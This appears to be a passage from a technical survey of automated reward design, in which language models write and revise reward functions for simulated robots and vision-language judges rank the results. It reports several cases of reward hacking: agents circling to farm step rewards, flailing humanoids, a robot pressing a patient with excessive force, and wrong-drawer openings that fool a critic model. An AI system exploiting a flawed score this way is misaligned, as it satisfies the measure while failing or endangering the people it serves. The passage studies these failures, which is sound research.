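5. The language model receives the winning program and a table of statistics from its training run, and writes 16 revised versions.
6. After five batches, Eureka returns the best reward from any of them.

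The first batch is not a revision, so each search has four rounds by the count used earlier. Ma and colleagues trained up to 400 policies per task across five independent searches. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors.

Writing 16 candidates at once protects the search from faulty code. At a hypothetical crash rate of 70%, all 16 would crash only about 0.3% of the time. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, the first batch contained at least one program that ran.

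Eureka keeps its prompt short by giving the language model only the best reward from the latest batch. After a bad batch, the model therefore revises a mediocre reward even if an earlier batch produced a better one, though the earlier reward can still be the final output. *MLREF* (2026) instead keeps a pool of reward components and returns to the previous pool when every new variant falls too far below the best result so far.

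### One batch on the button-press task

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a batch from a run of Eureka on a task in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight candidates instead of 16. All eight passed the checks that come before training, and Eureka then trained a policy on each for a million steps. The policy trained on the best candidate, labelled A, succeeded 89% of the time, while the one trained on the worst, H, never succeeded.

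Eureka kept A and discarded the other seven. It then showed the language model how A's components, including terms for reaching, pressing and centring, had changed over training, and the model revised A into A′. The researchers cite this edit when they observe that later rounds mainly tune the coefficients of a weighted sum and seldom change its structure much.

In this run, choosing among the first eight rewards mattered more than revision could, because the choice made the difference between 0% and 89%, while revising the best one could add at most 11 percentage points. An engineer working alone would probably have written only one of the eight, trained on it for a while, and then tried to work out what was wrong.

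### What the component statistics add

The task score measures how well a policy did but doesn't show why. Eureka therefore also records the value of every reward component at about ten points during training, along with the task score and episode length. The prompt includes guidance on how the language model should interpret these numbers. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes, the learning algorithm is failing to improve it, so the model should rescale, rewrite or remove it. The model should also rescale any component that is much larger than the others.

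Ma and colleagues tested the value of these statistics by removing them and leaving only the task score. The average score on nine robot tasks, measured relative to human-written rewards, fell by 28.6%, and it fell more for robots with more joints.

In one published example, a humanoid learns to run. Its reward was the sum of e^v, for forward speed v, and e^h, for torso height h. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. Because the height term barely changed, the language model replaced the two terms with e^(v/5) and e^(h/10) and added a penalty for energy use. The best task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

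By a rough calculation from the published values, running 0.1 metres per second faster raised the reward about 60 times as much as standing 10 cm taller under the old formula, but only about five times as much under the new one. The new exponents flattened the height term but shrank the speed term far more, so posture counted for more relative to speed than before.

Eureka selects edits by task score alone, so it can choose an edit even when the language model's explanation of it is wrong. In another example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations. The model added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. Above a threshold of 5, the penalty was e^(−10(ω − 5)), where ω is the speed of rotation. This penalty is about 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 but less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6, so it discourages rotation slightly above the threshold and has almost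 no effect on faster rotation. A person reviewing the code might have rejected the edit, but the task score rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

Some of these gains may also be luck, because Eureka trains each candidate only once during the search. If 16 candidates were equally good and single-run results had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the top scorer would look, on average, about 9 points better than it was. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, which removes most of this error from the reported results but not from the selections made during the search.

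### Eureka against human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with the reference rewards on 29 simulated tasks, 20 of which required two robot hands to work together. They report that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of 29. This figure apparently includes ties, because they also say that Eureka matched or exceeded human level on 24 tasks.

The other headline figure, an average improvement of 52%, uses the normalised score

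(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where each word stands for the task score of agents trained on that reward, and "sparse" means training on the task score itself. If sparse training scored 2, the human reward 6 and Eureka 8, the result would be 1.5, a 50% improvement. On a few tasks the ratio was enormous (one reward for opening a cabinet reached 11.98), so Ma and colleagues limited each task to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

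The comparison favored the human rewards because the training settings had been tuned for them. It also favored Eureka, which could use the task score throughout its search and whose headline results came from the best of its five searches. The results show that a large search guided by a reliable score could beat expert-written rewards, which was new in 2023.

Eureka can also start from a human-written reward. On a task in which two hands pour from a kettle into a bucket, this raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. P25's reward in the Hungry Thirsty study had this weakness.

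Language models seem to have the same weakness. At Sony AI, Michel Ma and colleagues (a different team from Eureka's) found that by changing only the weights, they could make nearly all of their generated racing rewards, including poor ones, agree almost perfectly with a good one. When they retrained agents on two of the reweighted rewards, one improved, while the other finished races in better positions but collided more. Near-perfect agreement on recorded driving therefore did not guarantee the same behaviour after training.

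### Comments from a person

Eureka needs a task score that a program can calculate. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead relies on feedback from a user. The system writes one reward at a time, so it has no candidates to rank. It trains a policy on that reward and shows the user a video of the agent. The user replies in ordinary language, without seeing the code, and the language model revises the reward.

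In one test, the instruction was to make a simulated four-legged robot lie down. The user did not want the orientation in which it lay down, and replied that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up". The next policy produced that orientation. The original instruction had not mentioned orientation, so the first reward arguably contained no error. The comment made the task more specific, which a fixed task score cannot do.

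Xie and colleagues also tried two rounds of comments on a harder task, stacking one cube on another. When the language model started from a similar reward written by an expert, the comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. They helped less when the first reward was poor. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so the test does not show how well ordinary users would do.

Eureka has a version that works in the same way, and Ma and colleagues published its complete exchange about a running humanoid:

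| Reward | What the agent did | What the person asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jumped forward from a squat | Running |
| 2 | Alternated its legs with its torso very low, like a duck | A more upright posture |
| 3 | Hopped on one foot | Upright running |
| 4 | (The person commented on the code) | The low-torso penalty, which the model had dropped |
| 5 | Ran with a safer, more stable gait | |

This took four rounds, more than the minimum count for any of the ten engineering projects compared earlier. The first two comments each removed an odd gait, but each time the next policy had a different one. The fourth comment corrected a mistake the language model had introduced while fixing something else, and the person could spot it only by reading the program. Shehata's dancing robot lost an earlier repair in much the same way.

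Ma and colleagues then showed 20 people videos of this agent and of the best one from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, although it ran somewhat slower. It had a lower task score because the score measured only progress towards a target.

### Preferences between videos

Commenting on one agent at a time does not show which of 16 agents is best. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) had people compare agents in pairs. *REvolve* also points out that Eureka's method is circular, because anyone who could write a good task score for considerate driving could probably have written a good reward just as easily. People can often judge such behaviour even when they cannot write a formula for it.

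In REvolve, evaluators watch two clips of 30 to 40 seconds, choose the better one or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work. The system turns the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a policy rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The ratings replace the task score, and the ticked feedback goes into the next prompt.

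REvolve also keeps more than one winner, dividing its rewards into 13 separate groups. The language model creates a new reward by either altering one component of an existing reward or combining components from two, with equal probability. The new reward joins a group only if its rating is at least the group's average. Hazra and colleagues argue that Eureka may settle on one approach too early because it discards every reward but the winner.

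The search requires considerable human labour. Ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs per generation, for a total of 1,400 judgements over seven generations. Computing took even longer. For the driving task, each generation of 16 policies needed about 50 hours on 16 processors, or roughly two weeks for the whole search.

### Models as judges

Michel Ma and colleagues had a model make most of those judgements instead. They wanted to produce a Gran Turismo 7 racing agent that matched GT Sophy, whose reward had taken Sony's engineers years to develop. They instructed the system only to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The system had no task score during the search.

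In each of four iterations, the language model described its proposed changes in English, then wrote the code for ten candidate reward functions. A filter based on the trajectory alignment coefficient cut these to five, and the system trained an agent on each. A vision-language model, which can interpret images, then received video and recorded data on the cars, covering up to three minutes of driving per agent in 15-second clips. It wrote a comparison of each pair of clips. A language model read these comparisons and chose the better agent in each of the ten possible pairs, and a statistical model calculated a ranking from the choices. One of the researchers watched the top agent and wrote a comment for the next iteration.

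The judge agreed with experienced players on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% agreement among the players. With only the recorded data it agreed on 71%, and with only the video on 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The players had judged from the video alone. A vision-language judge may therefore do much worse on tasks where the relevant measurements aren't available.

The researchers ran ten complete searches in each of three versions. They called a final agent valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five newly trained GT Sophy agents.

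| Version | Valid final agents |
|---|---|
| Five trained candidates per iteration, with a person's comments | 10 of 10 |
| One candidate per iteration, with a person's comments | 8 of 10 |
| Five trained candidates per iteration, with a model's comments | 3 of 10 |

Ten searches is a small sample, but a gap between ten and three is hard to attribute to chance. At most four comments per search accounted for most of the difference between a usable agent and an unusable one. The comments came from someone who worked on the project and knew what good racing looks like.

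*RDA* (2026) removes the person from the loop. A vision-language model first splits the instruction into subtasks, so "walk to the package and push it with both hands" could become approaching, placing the hands and pushing. The model then writes candidate rewards with one component for each subtask. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the rest of the loop. After training, the model scores every subtask from frames of each policy's behaviour, and the system keeps the reward with the highest mean score. It then revises both the reward and the list of subtasks, and can start training the next policies from the best one so far instead of from scratch.

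RDA is meant to avoid policies that reach the goal while ignoring the rest of the instruction, which a success rate cannot detect. Scoring the subtasks separately helps the model find what is missing, but averaging the scores can hide it again. In an invented example, one policy scores 1.0 for walking, 1.0 for pushing and 0.1 for moving naturally, while another scores 0.6 for all three. The first has the higher mean, 0.7 to 0.6, although the instruction asked for natural motion. Because the list of subtasks can change between rounds, a higher mean in a later round may also partly reflect an easier list.

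### DrEureka's safety instruction

A task score measured in simulation also cannot reflect damage that the simulator does not model, as Cassie and Olaf illustrated earlier. *DrEureka* (2024) extends Eureka to policies that have to run on real robots. It changes the reward search mainly by adding a safety instruction to the prompt, an instruction to produce stable, smooth motion. The language model can then include smoothness terms that the task score would never have led it to write.

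The instruction affects only what the model writes. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, DrEureka still ranks its candidates by the task score, as Eureka does. If one candidate neglected smoothness and its policy scored higher as a result, the search would select it. A designer who needs smooth motion could measure it and add it to the score, so that the search would also select for smoothness.

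After the search, DrEureka varies the simulated physics and finds the range of each parameter, such as friction, within which the policy still succeeds. The language model uses these ranges to decide how much randomness to add in training, so that the final policies can work on a real robot that differs from the simulated one. People then compare the policies on the robot. The researchers tried this on a new task, in which a four-legged robot balances and walks on a yoga ball. They had no reward or physics ranges from earlier projects to copy.

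### What people still supply

These systems automate the writing of rewards, the training runs and most of the revision. The table shows what replaces an engineer's judgement in each system.

| System | Candidates trained per batch | What picks the winner | What guides the revision | When the search stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka (2023) | 16 | Task score | Component statistics | After 5 batches |
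| Text2Reward (2023) | 1 | Nothing | A person's comments | After 2 rounds of comments in the stacking test |
| REvolve (2024) | 16 | People's preferences | People's ticked comments | After 7 generations, or at human level |
| Gran Turismo (2025) | 5 | A model's preferences | Component statistics and a person's comments | After 4 iterations |

People still write the task description, build the simulator, and prepare the language model's input. Text2Reward needs an expert to summarize the environment in code, and the Gran Turismo team gave the game's variables clear names and comments. People must also choose the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues found that changing these can change which reward is best. A reward from an automated search may therefore suit only the settings used in that search.

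The score or the judge is the most consequential thing people supply. Eureka's kettle task is described as pouring water into a bucket, but the task score counts a success whenever the spout is within a distance of 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. The rise from 11% to 91% is therefore an improvement at holding a kettle close to a bucket, and neither the language model nor the search had any way to distinguish that from pouring.

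People also decide when to stop, nearly always in advance, which makes the amount of computation predictable. *MLREF* runs to a preset maximum number of iterations, and its rollback only prevents a bad iteration from spoiling the next. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most searches ended after 40 trained policies. REvolve has the only stopping rule in the table based on behaviour: it can stop once an agent's rating equals that of a human driver. No agent reached that level in the driving task, so the limit of seven generations presumably ended the search, although Hazra and colleagues report that improvement had levelled off by the fifth.

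## What automated loops improve and what remains exploitable

Papers on automated reward design tend to use different tasks, language models and learning algorithms, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark called BIRD, which runs many of the methods in one program. The researchers used it to compare whole methods and their individual parts. They then watched the trained agents to see whether those with high scores behaved sensibly.

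### Six methods on the same budget

The comparison covers Eureka, REvolve, RDA, RF-Agent, R\* and CARD. RF-Agent arranges its rewards in a tree and chooses which branch to extend. R\* copies components from one reward into another and refits the numerical parameters. CARD writes one reward per round and trains on it only if that reward ranks stored successful episodes above failed ones.

Every method trained 40 policies per search, in five batches of eight, except CARD, which trained four policies. The 21 simulated tasks consisted of ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, five standard control tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, four Assistax tasks in which a robot assists a patient, and two HumanoidBench tasks in which a humanoid walks or crawls. The researchers repeated each search five or ten times.

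REvolve scored highest on every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA did. No other method was consistently better than the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than you would expect given how much less training it used.

It is unclear why REvolve performed best. The researchers ran it without its human judges and ranked its rewards by a computed score, so better judgement of behaviour cannot be the reason. REvolve also keeps several separate groups of rewards, but this may not explain the result either, because adding separate groups to other methods brought no clear benefit in a further test.

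### Thirty design choices and two new recipes

That further test covered 30 design choices on nine tasks. The researchers switched each choice on in whichever of Eureka, RDA and CARD it applied to, and measured the change in score. Four choices clearly helped:

- judging the saved policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last one
- summarising the feedback before showing it to the language model
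- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work.

If none of the 30 had any effect, about one of their 95% intervals would still show a benefit by chance, so most of these four benefits are probably real. Feedback on separate reward components showed no clear benefit. Ma and colleagues found this feedback valuable in Eureka, but they used other tasks and an older language model.

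The researchers then tried to improve RDA, testing 24 configurations on four of the harder Meta-World tasks. The result, ERA-U, makes five changes to RDA. The language model describes its design before writing the code, and the system judges the policy that did best under its own reward. The visual judge gives a continuous score and receives measurements as well as images. The search keeps its best reward until a new one beats it. A second version, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by a computed score instead of the visual judge's rating.

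ERA-U's success rate on the four tasks was 21 percentage points higher than RDA's, with a 95% interval from 11 to 32. The five choices don't account for all of this gain. The configuration ERA-U was developed from outperformed RDA by only one point, and the final step changed three things at once: which saved policy the system judged, when training stopped, and how many policies each search trained.

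The recipes carried over to new tasks. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second over all 21 tasks, and they ranked the same on the tasks not used in development. Older methods still had the highest average on seven tasks. ERA-U ranked above all the older methods even though its searches had no access to the benchmark score.

### What extra rounds buy

Scores improved less with each round, probably because later edits mostly adjust weights.

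One experiment tested whether feedback helps beyond the benefit of trying more rewards. It ran Eureka on ten Meta-World tasks and divided 16 candidate rewards into batches in different ways. These ranged from having the language model write one reward at a time, revising it after each training run, to having it write all 16 at once without feedback. The arrangement made no clear difference on seven tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), writing all 16 at once did worst.

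A calculation with invented numbers suggests why. If 40% of first attempts solve a task, at least one of 16 will almost certainly succeed, which leaves little for feedback to improve. If only 2% succeed, all 16 fail about 72% of the time, and a hint about what went wrong becomes valuable.

More candidates can partly replace feedback. A single batch of 80 candidates did about as well, on average over the ten tasks, as five batches with feedback in between. But on three of the harder tasks, a search whose batches grew from 5 to 40 candidates succeeded about 6 percentage points more often than the single batch.

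In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined what the feedback itself contributes. Their main tasks were small grid worlds in which an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. In DoorKey, agents trained on the language model's first reward succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 98% after up to three revisions. In the harder KeyCorridor, success rose from 31% to 87%.

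In one DoorKey failure, the reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so 50 steps earned as much as the task's maximum reward. The agent walked in circles, like the boat in the lagoon, and succeeded about 5% of the time. In other cases, the language model had misread the environment's code, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions.

The revision prompt named such failures, which helped more than the chance to try again. When the prompt included only the success rate and average reward and asked for an improvement, success fell to 69% in DoorKey and 12% in KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes to that prompt, without a diagnosis of the particular reward, brought success back up to 88% and 71%.

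That list could just as well go into the first prompt, so Wang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in which the model was given the common mistakes and the full details of the environment from the start.

| Language model | Task | First reward | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91% | 99.9% |
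| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 63% | 78% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but this is weaker evidence against revision than it may seem, because the test could not detect some improvements. With Opus 5 in KeyCorridor, four of the ten runs improved and six stayed the same. When only four runs change, the test cannot give a p-value below 0.125, however large the improvements are. The results still fall far short of the gains in the original comparison, and a good first prompt probably provides much of the benefit that revisions had added.

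### When the diagnosis is wrong

An automated loop can also try to fix a reward that isn't faulty. Wang and colleagues' program warned of an exploit whenever the average reward exceeded 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. They used it on two simulated running robots whose environment records no successes, so the success rate was always zero while the reward was around 2,000, and the program issued the warning in every round. The language model responded by removing parts of the reward that had been helping.

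The researchers replaced the rule with one based on whether the reward was rising or falling. The false alarms stopped, but the revised rewards still brought no reliable gain. One of the robots, a one-legged hopper, had needed more training rather than a new reward. With the default reward, it reached a return of 882 when trained for as many episodes as the original loop had used in total, while the loop had reached 525.

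The warning could reduce success even in the grid worlds. In a small test with three runs per version, turning it off raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Results in that task varied so much between runs that the size of the effect is uncertain.

A reward can also look bad because the agent has not yet trained enough to benefit from it. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards by briefly training copies of a partly trained agent, each on a different reward, and comparing them by the same measure of success. In a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, early tests gave unstable rankings or favoured a reward for intermediate progress. Later tests consistently favoured a reward closer to the task itself.

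Wu and colleagues then trained agents on the progress reward for a short time and switched them to the later one.

| Training | Peak success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training to match the cost of the tests | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up on the progress reward, then a switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long, then a switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |

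Extra training explains much of the difference in peak score but none of the difference in final score, though both scores are averages of eight runs that varied widely. When language models wrote the candidates, the same short warm-up raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of rewards but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with another, so Wu and colleagues do not recommend a fixed schedule. Their result still exposes a limit of searches like Eureka's, which train a new agent on each reward from start to finish and so cannot discover that two rewards work best one after the other.

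### More detailed instructions

A list of coding mistakes improves the first reward, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) found that an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better agreement with it than no description at all. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, they used Gemini 3 to generate rewards for three tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and driving on a highway. They measured how closely each generated reward agreed with the true one using the trajectory alignment coefficient on 500 recorded episodes.

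One alternative to writing rewards directly from a prompt is to have two language models discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the severity of restrictions. The program then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, asks which is better, and calculates weights that fit the answers, without ever running the environment. The resulting rewards agreed with the true ones far more closely than the directly written rewards did.

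The answers came from the true reward or from a language model that had read a description of the goal, so the study does not show how well the method works with people. Its results fit the earlier evidence from Gran Turismo that language models choose sensible quantities to reward but often weight them badly.

### Distance from the reference reward

BIRD tested whether a successful search gradually rediscovers the reward an expert would have written. It used EPIC distance, which Adam Gleave and others introduced in 2021 to compare two reward functions without training an agent on either.

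EPIC first adjusts both rewards so that any potential-based shaping drops out. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, meaning single steps from one state to the next. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change ρ, so two rewards that differ only in scale or in potential-based shaping have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exactly opposite ones a distance of 1.

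On Meta-World, the best rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD in each of five rounds were about 0.2 away from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. The Gran Turismo method's best rewards were about 0.3 away, and random rewards averaged 0.65. The language models therefore wrote rewards much like the expert's from the first round.

Further rounds did not bring the methods closer. Between the first round and the last, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task (four methods, ten tasks) and rose significantly in ten. Chance could easily explain the one fall but is unlikely to explain the ten rises. The average increase was small, at most 0.06 for any method. On the MuJoCo tasks, the distance also rose for Eureka and RDA, stayed the same for the Gran Turismo method, and fell for CARD.

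This drift is not evidence of misalignment. A reference reward is one engineer's attempt to make a task learnable, and it may be wrong. A search can also move away from it by finding a reward that is easier to learn from, as when the exhaustive search in Hungry Thirsty selected reward values quite unlike the task score. In BIRD, distance from the reference reward had almost no correlation with agent performance.

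A small EPIC distance does not rule out exploits either, because the sampled transitions came from policies that could already do the task and may not contain those exploits. The trajectory alignment coefficient has the same limitation.

### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained agents to see what the scores had missed. They rated on five-point scales how fully each agent had done the task and how natural its behaviour looked, without knowing which method had produced the clip.

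Their ratings of task completion had a rank correlation with the benchmark score of 0.78 on Meta-World, but only 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench.

The clearest failures occurred on HumanoidBench. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward's threshold for success, but the robots flailed as they moved, and raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To check that the learning algorithm wasn't solely responsible, the researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, the other made it rock in place, and both earned a comparable reward.

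The walking reward multiplies terms for upright posture, speed and low effort, and none of them describes a step. The scripted robots show that very strange movement can still score well, but the researchers did not report what an ordinary walk would earn, so it is unclear which would score higher. If an ordinary walk would, the agents had stopped at a poor solution, and longer training might fix the gait without any change to the reward.

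The most worrying case came from Assistax, where a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent the patient's preferences. The fault was therefore measurable, but the score used in the search gave it too little weight.

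Only two people rated the clips, and both had worked on the project. They agreed well about completion (a correlation of 0.83 on the clips both had seen) but less well about naturalness (0.54). Still, hardly anyone would dispute that a robot hopping backwards is not walking normally, and a force of 3 kilonewtons does not depend on a rater's judgment.

### Judges that look accurate

Because success rates miss such faults, RDA and ERA-U rely on a vision-language judge. People had trouble judging some of the BIRD tasks from video, and a model has the same trouble when the camera hides what matters. In Assistax, raters often could not tell whether the tool was touching the patient. The researchers also discovered, only because they watched the clips themselves, that the judge had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome.

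On weak policies, the judge, Opus 5, was about as close to the benchmark score as the human raters were. On the best policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The judge's accuracy matters most when a search has to choose between good candidates.

Some researchers train a policy directly on a model's ratings. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged from images whether a robot had completed its task. The robot's reward rose throughout training, but it never learned the task.

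Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a fault that is harder to notice because real success rises with it. They trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using as its reward the scores of Robometer, a model that rates videos of robots. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When they trained on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

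Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. In most of the failures, the robot achieved little, and these were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Training often includes a penalty for departing from the starting policy π₀. The best policy under that penalty gives each course of behaviour τ a probability

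π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β),

where r(τ) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. The table applies this to the drawer task in simplified form, giving every attempt the average score of its group and setting β to 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Weight e^(2r) | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Upper drawer opened instead | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% |
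| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% |

Opening the wrong drawer scores slightly less than opening the right one, but it becomes more common because it scores far more than the failures it replaces. The measured shares after training were 27% and 25%. The fault also appeared on a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer 24% of the time after training on Robometer's scores and 10% of the time after training on the completion record.

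The formula suggests a test that needs no training. The designer runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes, and checks whether the exploit scores higher than the behaviour it would displace. The test correctly predicted the direction in all nine of Luo and colleagues' experiments, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. In one experiment, a robot that had to stack a red cube stacked the wrong cube in 69% of attempts, up from 20%.

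To repair the reward, the program moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position and rendered the images again before Robometer scored them. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, and the wrong-drawer rate on the real robot was 11%. Both the test and the repair require someone to have thought of the exploit, and the repair also requires training in a simulator.

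### Cheap repairs or a harder search

Automation has made repairs much faster. On average, a BIRD search took five or six hours on eight virtual processors for Meta-World and about a day on a single graphics processor for HumanoidBench. Sony AI's engineers needed at least a week to train one revision of GT Sophy.

Repairs that take little effort can also fix real faults. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), which introduced RDA, describes a humanoid that had to push a package with both hands. It soon delivered the package every time, but did so by leaning on it with its torso. The visual judge detected the weak hand contact. The language model then multiplied the reward for moving the package by a contact measure that was zero unless both hands touched the package, which removed the benefit of leaning. The agent's rating for following the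 instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search. Eureka's agent, which threw the package, scored 0.28.

Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on this rating and Eureka averaged 0.47, though their success rates were similar. GPT-4.1 produced the ratings, and RDA used GPT-5 as its judge. Human ratings would be more convincing, because two models from the same company may well miss the same faults.

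The less favourable reading is that an automated loop optimises harder against its score and discovers exploits that an engineer with time to try only three rewards would never have found. Which reading applies depends on whether the best exploit scores higher than a proper solution. In a hypothetical example, 20% of trained policies do the task properly, 10% use an exploit, and the rest fail with low scores. The search keeps the policy with the highest score.

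| Policies trained | Chance of keeping an exploit that outscores the honest solution | Chance of keeping an exploit that scores below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | 11% |
| 40 | 99% | 0.01% |

Searching over many candidate rewards eliminates exploits that score poorly on the success measure, but it will almost certainly select an exploit that scores well. A larger search is therefore likely to help on most Meta-World tasks, where the success measure agrees well with human judgement. On HumanoidBench and Assistax, the agreement is poor, and a larger search may only find better ways to satisfy the wrong measure. The BIRD researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as the methods improve.

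These experiments have not shown that longer searches produce less natural behavior. They did not compare the naturalness of early and late winners, or of automated and human-written rewards, so the flailing humanoids could be as common after one round as after five. Having people rate the highest-scoring policy after 1, 8 and 40 policies have been trained would settle the question for a given task. This would take only a few clips per search, and the raters would see the high-scoring policies, where the visual judge made its largest errors.
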